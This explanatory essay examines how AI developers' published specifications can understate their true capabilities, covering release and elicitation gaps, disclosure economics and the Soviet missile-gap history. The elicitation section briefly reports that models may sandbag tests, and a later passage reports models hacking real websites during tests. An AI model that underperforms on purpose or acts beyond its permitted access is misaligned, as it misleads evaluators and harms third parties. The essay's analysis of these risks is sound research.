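# Hidden capabilities: why an AI developer's published specifications may understate what it can do, and how outsiders can bound the gap

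## What published specifications show and what they leave out

AI developers publish some technical facts about their models and withhold others, so the public record can understate what a company is able to do. In August 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which it did not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The most capable model it had released was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

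A published specification is any technical fact that a developer makes public about a system, such as its size, a benchmark score or the result of a safety test. Many of these facts appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, abilities and risks. Developers publish cards when they release models, and the cards become outdated. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that it was "the most capable model we have ever trained". That may have been true then, but training of Model 2 ended in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic fixed two typos in model names in the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a day after publishing it, but even a corrected card describes only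 one model on one date.

In September Anthropic described the cyber capabilities of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as the strongest of "any model we have released". The word "released" leaves Model 2 out of the comparison, so a reader cannot tell from that sentence whether Model 2 is better or worse at hacking.

### What goes into the public record

When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), a system card, a price and a context length (how much text the model can take in at once). It usually leaves out the model's size, training data and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It also tends to leave out models it has not released.

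*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a yearly scoring of how open developers are. It found that companies tend to disclose how their models did on tests of capability and risk, and disclose least about training data, training compute and what happens after deployment. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators covering model size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Documents can also arrive late. Google took so long to release the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers raised the matter, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency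 in AI is on the Decline* recounts.

The index's finding on test results is limited because companies say little about their testing methods. Readers see the score but don't learn how hard the testers tried.

Even an unusually frank report can understate a developer's progress. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and might help others develop AI faster.

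### The release gap and the elicitation gap

One reason a company's published record may understate what it can do is the release gap, the difference in capability between the best model it has and the best it has released. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney describe systems "considerably ahead of what the public can access" as increasingly normal inside the big companies.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a single model, which may well be public, and what better elicitation would draw out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) treats prompts and searchable databases as part of an AI system because they strongly affect what it can do. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and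 repeated attempts, also has a strong effect.

Repeated attempts alone can open a wide gap. Take a model that solves a certain problem on 20% of its tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester who allows one attempt reports 20%. Someone who allows ten, and has a cheap way of checking which answer is right, gets 89% out of the same model. (Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is usually smaller.)

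A developer knows about its release gap and can decide to hide it, but it may not know about its elicitation gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists among the limitations of its assessment that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". A model may also sandbag, performing below its ability during a test, either on human instructions or of its own accord. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. Anyone with access to a released model can narrow the elicitation gap without the developer's help by trying better prompts and a better harness, but outsiders cannot do this with a model they cannot run.

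If capability is measured on a single scale, the highest level a developer has reached equals the published score of its best released model, plus that model's elicitation gap, plus the release gap. Outsiders can see only the published score.

That sum needs a common scale, and the closest thing to one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index by fitting a statistical model to results from 59 benchmarks, and it currently covers 264 models. Epoch AI uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different test settings and drops any model with fewer than four results. An unreleased model therefore has no public ECI unless somebody publishes scores for it. Anthropic's in-house variant of the index is a separate measure, and its values do not belong on Epoch's public leaderboard.

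### Unreleased models and internal deployment

An unreleased model exists inside a company but is not available to outside users, and sometimes the company does not use it either. Internal deployment means using a model for a company's own work, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Stix and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Their definition suits a study of how to govern systems that outsiders never see, but it would exclude a public model that half the company's engineers use every day.

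In August 2026, Anthropic staff made heavy use of both Mythos 5, which had been released, and Model 2, which had not. According to Mowshowitz, a third model, "Model 1", was roughly on a par with Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely inside or outside the company. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The number of unreleased models would therefore be a poor guide to how much hidden capability a developer is using.

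A release gap may not close with time. Stix and colleagues think it likely that companies will use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. System cards accompany releases, so they would not cover these systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment covered the company as a whole rather than any one release. The terms were generous to the companies. Any of them could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could redact that information, usually without METR having to disclose the redactions.

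### What a test result can and cannot bound

Most outsiders have no such access and must infer bounds on a system's capability from what they can see. The true capability is at least as high as the lower bound and no higher than the upper bound.

A successful test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model finds a software flaw without help, it is capable of finding that flaw, even if it later fails on other software. This holds only if the answer was not in the training data and luck is not a plausible explanation. To correct for guessing, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing counts as zero.

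A failed test does not by itself set an upper bound on what a developer's AI can do. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool it needed. Even if the testers did everything right, the developer may have a better model that they didn't test.

METR's best-known measurement estimates how long a software task a model can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower bound, while the upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate.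 The uncertainty is mostly about how much higher the model's ability might be, because it failed too few tasks. Even 66 hours would be a limit only on the model as METR ran it, in METR's harness.

When a model passes nearly every test, even its developer has only a lower bound on what it can do. In a passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

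An upper bound has to come from some further fact about the world, such as a limit on resources. A developer cannot use more training compute than its chips can supply in the time available, and outsiders can sometimes estimate what chips it has. This sets a firm cap on compute but only a loose one on capability, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. An observer who had assumed a steady return on each unit of compute would have set the bound too low.

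A known release delay can also bound the gap. If a developer always releases a model within six months of its first working version, any model it is hiding is less than six months old, so its hidden lead is at most six months of progress. How much capability that represents depends on the pace of progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twice the old pace, which would put a year's worth of earlier progress into six months. METR's full range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, or about 8 to 18 months' worth. This bound doesn't apply to a model like Model 2, which the developer never intends to release.

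The last route is to look for traces that a stronger system would have left. The more likely such traces were, the stronger the evidence from their absence. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a developer has a much stronger model, and believes there is a 90% chance that such a model would have left a visible trace by now. If no trace appears, and traces never appear without such a model, the probability that the model exists drops from 50% to about 9%. If the chance of a trace was only 30%, the probability drops to about 41%, which hardly bounds the gap. In practice, most of the disagreement is over the chance of a trace, which is lower if the developer takes care to leave none.

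### What outsiders can observe

A test launch or product launch lets outsiders observe how a system performs. Foreign radar can track a missile in flight, and customers can try a new model on the day it ships. Computing power is hard to conceal at scale because it requires buildings, chips and electricity. If outsiders can learn when a model first worked, they can compare that date with its public release date to calculate the release lag, the time between the two.

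Published results can reveal a model before its release. Acharya and Delaney note that in 2025 an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the result was public months before the model's release. Incidents also expose abilities that no one set out to demonstrate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models hacked three real websites during tests that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and the company found out only in a later review.

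Leaks can also reveal a model before its developer publishes specifications. In March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, including draft announcements of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with selected customers. The system card for Mythos Preview is dated April 7, twelve days after the first press report. Since customers were already testing the model when that report appeared, it must have existed for more than twelve days before its specifications became public.

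### When public claims run too high

The leaked drafts were marketing copy. One called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). A developer has reasons to promote its models, so such a claim doesn't establish a lower bound on capability until someone tests it.

Honest measurements can also overstate progress. In METR's investigation, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR added that the index behind its own estimate of Anthropic's pace covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

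Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes that worry much further, arguing that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. A high score is still a lower bound, but only on performance at tasks like those in the test. Applying it to a company's daily research requires separate evidence. Naam could check this for OpenAI and Google, but he uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not released figures in the same detail.

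## Why developers publish some facts and withhold others

A company that withholds a fact leaves customers and investors to guess at it, and they may guess low. Two papers published in 1981 argued that a seller would therefore disclose nearly all the verifiable facts about its product, including unflattering ones. AI developers don't do this. Economists have since found several reasons for a firm to keep quiet, and what outsiders can infer from a developer's silence depends on which reason applies.

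### Why a seller would disclose everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say as much or as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

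Suppose firms' quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay for the average, 50. Every firm above 50 would gain by proving its quality, so those firms disclose, and the average among the silent firms falls to 25. The firms between 25 and 50 then want to disclose too, which lowers the silent average to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It can stop only at a threshold T where a firm of quality T earns as much by staying silent as by disclosing. Disclosing earns that firm T, and silence earns it T/2, the average of everything below T. These are equal only when T is zero, so every firm except the worst discloses.

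Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to withhold nothing.

A reader who took this view of AI developers would infer a lot from small differences in wording. Anthropic compared its September models only with others it had "released", so Grossman's buyer would conclude that some unreleased model must be at least as good at hacking. This assumes Anthropic wants to look as strong as possible at hacking, which isn't obvious, since regulators also read what it publishes.

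The argument also depends on three assumptions that can fail: disclosure costs the firm nothing, outsiders can check what the firm discloses, and they know the firm has the information.

### Costs and missing evidence

Suppose disclosure costs the firm an amount c, because it must pay an auditor or because rivals learn something useful. Robert Verrecchia published the classic version of this model in 1983, and Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, gives the derivation. Assume again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that firms disclose if their quality is above a threshold T. A firm of quality x that discloses ends up with x − c, while a silent firm gets the average quality of all silent firms, which is T/2. The firm at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

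With c = 15, the threshold is 30. A firm of quality 30 gets 30 − 15 = 15 if it discloses and 15, the average quality of the silent firms, if it stays silent. A firm of quality 29 stays silent, even though buyers then value it at only 15, because disclosing would leave it with 14. Once c reaches 50, no firm gains by disclosing, because even the best firm would get 100 − 50 = 50, the same as it gets by staying silent.

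Disclosure leaves these firms worse off on average. With c = 15, 70% of them disclose and pay the cost, so the average firm ends up with 39.5, compared with 50 if all had stayed silent. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. A standing policy of not discussing model size works a little like such a commitment. Once customers know that a developer never discloses the size of its models, they have no particular reason to think badly of its latest model when the size is left out.

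Firms may also stay silent when disclosure would not hurt their business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the model that Smith takes from this paper, a manager may have no evidence to show and cannot prove it, so investors can't be sure that a silent manager is hiding bad news.

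Let quality be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let the manager have evidence with probability one half. Managers who have evidence disclose it if quality is above T. Half of all firms are silent because they have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. Another T/2 of all firms are silent because they are hiding a quality below T, and their average quality happens to be T/2 as well. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent firm at the average over both:

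(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

The firm at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when this average equals T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 29% of the silent firms are withholding information, and the rest have none to disclose.

This matters even when the chance of missing evidence is well below one half. If p is the probability that the manager has no evidence, the same steps give T = √p / (1 + √p). When p is 10%, the threshold is still 0.24, so nearly a quarter of the managers who have evidence can hide it.

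Smith suggests using the cost model when a firm clearly has the information, and Dye's model when outsiders can't be sure it does. Both situations arise in AI. A developer knows how large its model is and how much compute it used in training, so if it doesn't publish those figures, it presumably expects to lose something by publishing them. But it may not know whether its model can design a novel toxin or run a cyberattack from start to finish, because it hasn't tested for these capabilities or has tested for them badly. If a system card gives no result for such a capability, the developer may therefore be withholding a bad result or may have none to report.

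Outsiders can infer more from silence in the disclosure-cost model than in Dye's. If disclosure costs 15 and everyone knows it, a silent firm's quality is at most 30. In Dye's model, a silent firm may lack evidence, and such a firm could have any quality, so silence lowers outsiders' estimate of quality but sets no upper bound on it.

### When audiences want different things

In both models, the only audience is buyers, who reward good news. A developer's announcements also reach rivals, who may copy what they learn, and regulators, who may restrict a system that looks dangerous. If revealing strength can hurt a firm as well as help it, the strongest firms also have a reason to keep quiet.

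In the earlier example, firms have quality from 0 to 100 and disclosure is free. Suppose a regulator now bans any product shown to be above 80, and that it can't act without proof. A firm that reveals such a quality gets nothing, so every firm above 80 stays silent, as do the firms below some threshold T. The silent firms at the top cover 20 points of the range and average 90, and those at the bottom cover T points and average T/2, so buyers value a silent firm at (T²/2 + 1,800) / (T + 20). Setting that equal to T gives T² + 40T − 3,600 = 0, so T is about 43.2.

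Firms with values between 43.2 and 80 disclose them. A silent firm is either below 43.2 or above 80, with about a 32% chance of being above 80. An observer who had learned from Grossman to treat silence as bad news would badly underestimate nearly a third of the silent firms. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with a similar outcome. In that model, another party may take an action that harms the disclosing firm, good news makes that action more likely, and firms disclose only moderate values.

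For Smith, perhaps the most important condition for disclosure is whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. If a firm reveals that it has cut costs or made a technical advance that others can't easily use, rivals may pull back, so both investors and competition give it a reason to publish. If it reveals strong demand for a product they all sell, rivals expand, so it has a reason to withhold the news.

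A high benchmark score shows that a developer is ahead but seems to give rivals little help in catching up. They would learn much more from details of the data, the architecture or the training. This would explain why the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies more willing to publish test results than facts about training. But rivals also learn from a surprising score that something is possible, and that may be enough to make them try it.

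Secrecy may also be pointless if rivals will enter the market anyway. In a model by Darrough and Stoughton that Smith summarises, an established firm decides whether to reveal its prospects to one possible entrant. If entry is cheap or the entrant already expects the market to be good, it will probably enter whatever the firm does, so the firm might as well disclose its prospects to please investors. By this reasoning, an AI developer would gain little by hiding that its market is attractive, since its rivals are already spending heavily, but it would still gain by hiding how its models work.

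Reputation can also lead a developer to withhold good news. In *False Modesty* (2005), Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To modeled a sender whose audience already expects it to be strong. In their model, the weakest senders with good news are the most eager to disclose it, so an announcement can make the sender look worse, and a strong sender may withhold it. They tested the model's predictions by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A leading AI developer might withhold a good score on an easy benchmark for the same reason. Harbaugh and To found that a sender with a strong reputation can benefit if somebody else discloses the news or a rule forces it to, which gives a developer one selfish reason to welcome outside testers or disclosure laws.

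States face the same choice with secret weapons and intelligence methods. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine capabilities that lose much of their value once an opponent knows about them. Revealing such a capability can deter the opponent in peacetime, but it also lets the opponent develop a countermeasure that could make the capability useless in a war. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the opponent would struggle to counter it and if the state has other ways of doing the same job. For example, a state with three ways of tracking enemy submarines risks much less by revealing one of them than a state that has only one.

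By this reasoning, a developer would publicise achievements that rivals can't copy from the announcement. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited around 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, which it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its newest public model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, and the proof doesn't show anyone how to train such a model. The proof is therefore close to Grossman's ideal of a claim that others can verify, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the comparison with Astra. Liberty also notes a controversy over how OpenAI got the result and who deserves the credit.

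None of these models explains why firms volunteer bad news, which Smith says managers often do. He mentions the fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for being forthcoming. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked three real websites during tests is hard to explain as an attempt to look either strong or harmless. A company might still publish it for credibility, or because the websites' owners were likely to find out.

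Smith also warns that predictions in this field are very sensitive to assumptions. For example, whether competing firms share information can depend on whether they compete on price or quantity, and on whether the information concerns costs or demand. The models are more useful for understanding what silence could mean than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### Why AI developers hold models back

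For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

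Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers, some saying that it would vary by company. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use". This is a weaker claim, because someone could believe it and still expect most such models to reach the public eventually.

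The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found some by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others by asking interviewees to recommend people who had thought deeply about it, which probably favoured people who take the subject seriously. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the answers behind the headline figures. The participants were also mostly scientists, who don't necessarily decide what their companies release. The reasons they gave are still useful, and a year later there are examples on both sides. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily with no plan to release it, while OpenAI used Astra internally and then put it on sale.

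Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy and came up in 12 of the 25 interviews. A model that speeds up research would speed up a competitor's research too, if the competitor could buy it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" in a post of 5 September that Liberty quotes. He said productivity had jumped so much that his team brought some of its plans forward by six months.

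Sottiaux had a product to sell when he wrote this, and teams are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR found at Anthropic. But the incentive he describes doesn't depend on the exact number of months. Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than it leaks away. If each unreleased model helps the company build the next one before rivals catch up with the last, releasing a model doesn't close the gap, because the company has already moved on to its successor.

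Limited computing power came up in ten interviews. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One participant, who had left a leading AI company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. If so, a developer would have to charge customers ten times what the computing cost for selling it to be the better choice. The ratio was illustrative, not measured, and would fall as the company ran out of good experiments. But it shows how a developer could lose money by releasing a model that customers would pay for.

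Six interviews raised security or the spread of capabilities to others. Much of this worry concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's. A rival can distil any model it can query often enough, but not from benchmark scores alone, so a developer can protect itself by publishing a model's scores and keeping the model private. A PhD student in the study expected companies to distil their own models, keeping a large one private and selling cheaper ones trained on its outputs. The release gap would then be part of the business plan, and even a complete and accurate specification of the public model would describe a weaker model than the one the company uses.

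The study's security category also includes the fear that other people would misuse a model, so it can't show how much of the caution is about safety and how much is about business. The two motives often occur together. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left technical details out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, and Anthropic cited both when it redacted METR's evidence this year. A company that cares only about safety might publish exactly the same documents as one that cares only about its rivals. To tell the motives apart, outsiders would need to look at choices where the two conflict, such as whether the company gives sensitive details to a safety tester who has promised not to pass them on.

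Developers may also leave out facts because they lack the time to document them. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared seven models on 21 measures of transparency. The group found that documentation got worse as companies moved to releasing models through gradual updates. David Robusto, who wrote the comparison, said that documenting every update takes a lot of time and resources, though he also thought that secrecy brought a "large competitive advantage".

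Participants in ten of the interviews, however, said that companies would have to release their best models because they depend on investors and revenue. This argument came up in nearly as many interviews as competitive advantage did. A startup founder argued that "holding a model back is expensive" for companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year. Participants in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, with predictions ranging from reporting requirements to an FBI raid. In three, they suggested that secrecy might fail anyway because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other people make the same discoveries. The counts show how often participants raised each argument, but not how much weight a company would give it.

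A company short of cash might therefore release models earlier than one with a rich parent company. The study doesn't test this, although some participants suggested that research labs inside larger technology companies could more easily withhold models.

### Accurate figures can still be selective

Developers who choose what to publish might also exaggerate it. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and compared its own score with the one the developer had reported. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

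| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

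None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so its figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The average excess was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

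The check would have caught only fairly large exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to inflate its score by roughly four to six points to be flagged. The check also covers only one benchmark and one model per company, and its newest models date from 2025. It is decent evidence that big developers don't invent their scores, at least when anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but it isn't evidence about models that nobody outside the company can run.

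A report can be accurate without being complete, as Milgrom's paper shows. In a second version of his model, the salesman has many facts but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Everything he says is true, and a sensible buyer assumes that each fact he left out is no better than the worst one he mentioned. Suppose a developer runs ten comparable benchmarks and publishes its three best scores, 92, 88 and 85. Readers who know about the other seven should assume that the model scored 85 or less on each.

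That gives outsiders an upper bound on unpublished results, but they can use it only if they know that the developer ran the tests and wanted to look good on them. The same page could omit both a low score on a coding benchmark and a high score on a bioweapons test. Epoch AI's check would not reveal these omissions, because it compares only available scores. A developer that ran fifty tests and published its five best results could pass the check on all five.

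## Two historical tests: Soviet missiles and the Data Encryption Standard

When governments and companies release old secrets, historians can check how well outsiders guessed them. Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had ready to fire. In the 1970s IBM published an encryption algorithm in full but kept the reasons for its design secret, and academic cryptographers took about 16 years to discover an attack that the designers already knew.

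### Boasts, launches and estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Less than six weeks later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011.

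The tests were real, so they gave a sound lower bound on what Soviet rockets could do. But they didn't show how many missiles were ready on launchers, and the Soviet Union would have needed a large number to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack.

At first the agencies estimated that number from what Soviet industry could do. In December 1957 the CIA (1957) expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought it could have 500 within another two or three years. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 launchers.

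US analysts couldn't see into Soviet factories, but they could detect test launches from Tyuratam, the ICBM test range in Kazakhstan. In August 1959 the CIA's director asked the Hyland panel, a group of engineers and officers, to review the evidence. The panel knew of ten tests up to November 1958 and had expected another 20 to 30 by July 1959, but only 15 had taken place. It concluded that the programme's pace was "deliberate", whereas the agencies had earlier suspected a crash effort. It still thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

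The table shows how the estimates of operational launchers changed. Each National Intelligence Estimate gave the agreed or leading view, and agencies that disagreed added their own figures. Most of the numbers come from Parkinson and Potter. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 rows come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

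| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
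| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

Analysts based the low figures in the February 1960 estimate on the output of one missile factory and the high figures on two. The high figure of 200 launchers was a safe upper limit on what the Soviet Union could have deployed by mid-1961, but the estimate was a poor forecast, because even the low figure of 140 was 35 times the number actually deployed.

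Officials knew that capacity and intention differed. In 1959 the US defence secretary testified that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to get a more comfortable answer, and they questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, for most of a day.

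The change made sense, but the agencies knew little about Soviet intentions. Their best evidence was that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which US analysts called the SS-6. They inferred that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was enormous, and its supercooled fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long. The September 1961 estimators concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The continued testing was consistent with that plan too, especially since the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft.

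Bird and Bird add in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the military services expected these estimates to affect their shares of the defence budget. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, came closest to the truth. Because they had a budgetary reason to give low figures, their accuracy is weak evidence that they had interpreted the launches better.

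### Inference from missing launches

An observer can learn something from the absence of launches if she knows roughly how many a programme would need. Suppose a programme of a given size would produce λ detectable launches on average over some period. If we split the period into n short intervals, each with a λ/n chance of containing a launch, and assume the intervals are independent, the chance of no launches is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the intervals get shorter.

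If λ is 6, the chance of seeing no launches is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. An observer who sees none can nearly rule out a programme of that size, unless she had very strong reasons to believe in it beforehand. The same calculation gives an upper bound. When λ is 3, the chance of seeing no launches is about 5%, so she can reject, at the usual 95% level, any programme that would be expected to produce more than three detectable launches.

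The bound weakens if she might miss a launch. If she detects each one with probability d, and the programme makes six launches on average, she expects to see 6d of them, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−6d). That chance is 5% when d = 0.5 and 30% when d = 0.2. The 95% bound on the number of actual launches rises from 3 when she detects every launch to 6 when d = 0.5 and 15 when d = 0.2.

Silence is even weaker evidence if the programme might not need tests. If q is the chance that it could go ahead without any, the chance of silence is q + (1 − q)e^(−λd). When q is 20%, this never falls below 20%, however good her radar is. The same formula applies if the radar might be broken for the whole period and miss every launch, with q as the chance that it is broken.

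The Hyland panel saw some launches, but fewer than it expected. If the true average had been 20, the bottom of the panel's expected range, the same kind of calculation gives a 16% chance of 15 launches or fewer. If the average had been 30, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The shortfall was therefore strong evidence against the fastest programme the panel had in mind, but weak evidence against the slowest. These percentages are rough because engineers schedule launches and stop after a failure, so launches aren't independent.

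Tyuratam did stop launching for about three months in the autumn of 1960. At the 1959 rate, observers would have expected about five launches in that time, and the probability of seeing none by chance would have been 0.7%. They could safely conclude that something had changed, but not that the Soviet Union had given up on missiles. A new ICBM had exploded at the range in October, killing or injuring hundreds of people, and the commander of the Soviet rocket forces died at the same time, officially in an air crash. Meanwhile, builders were working on a launch complex at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow, which they had started in 1959, so the missile force could grow even without launches from Tyuratam.

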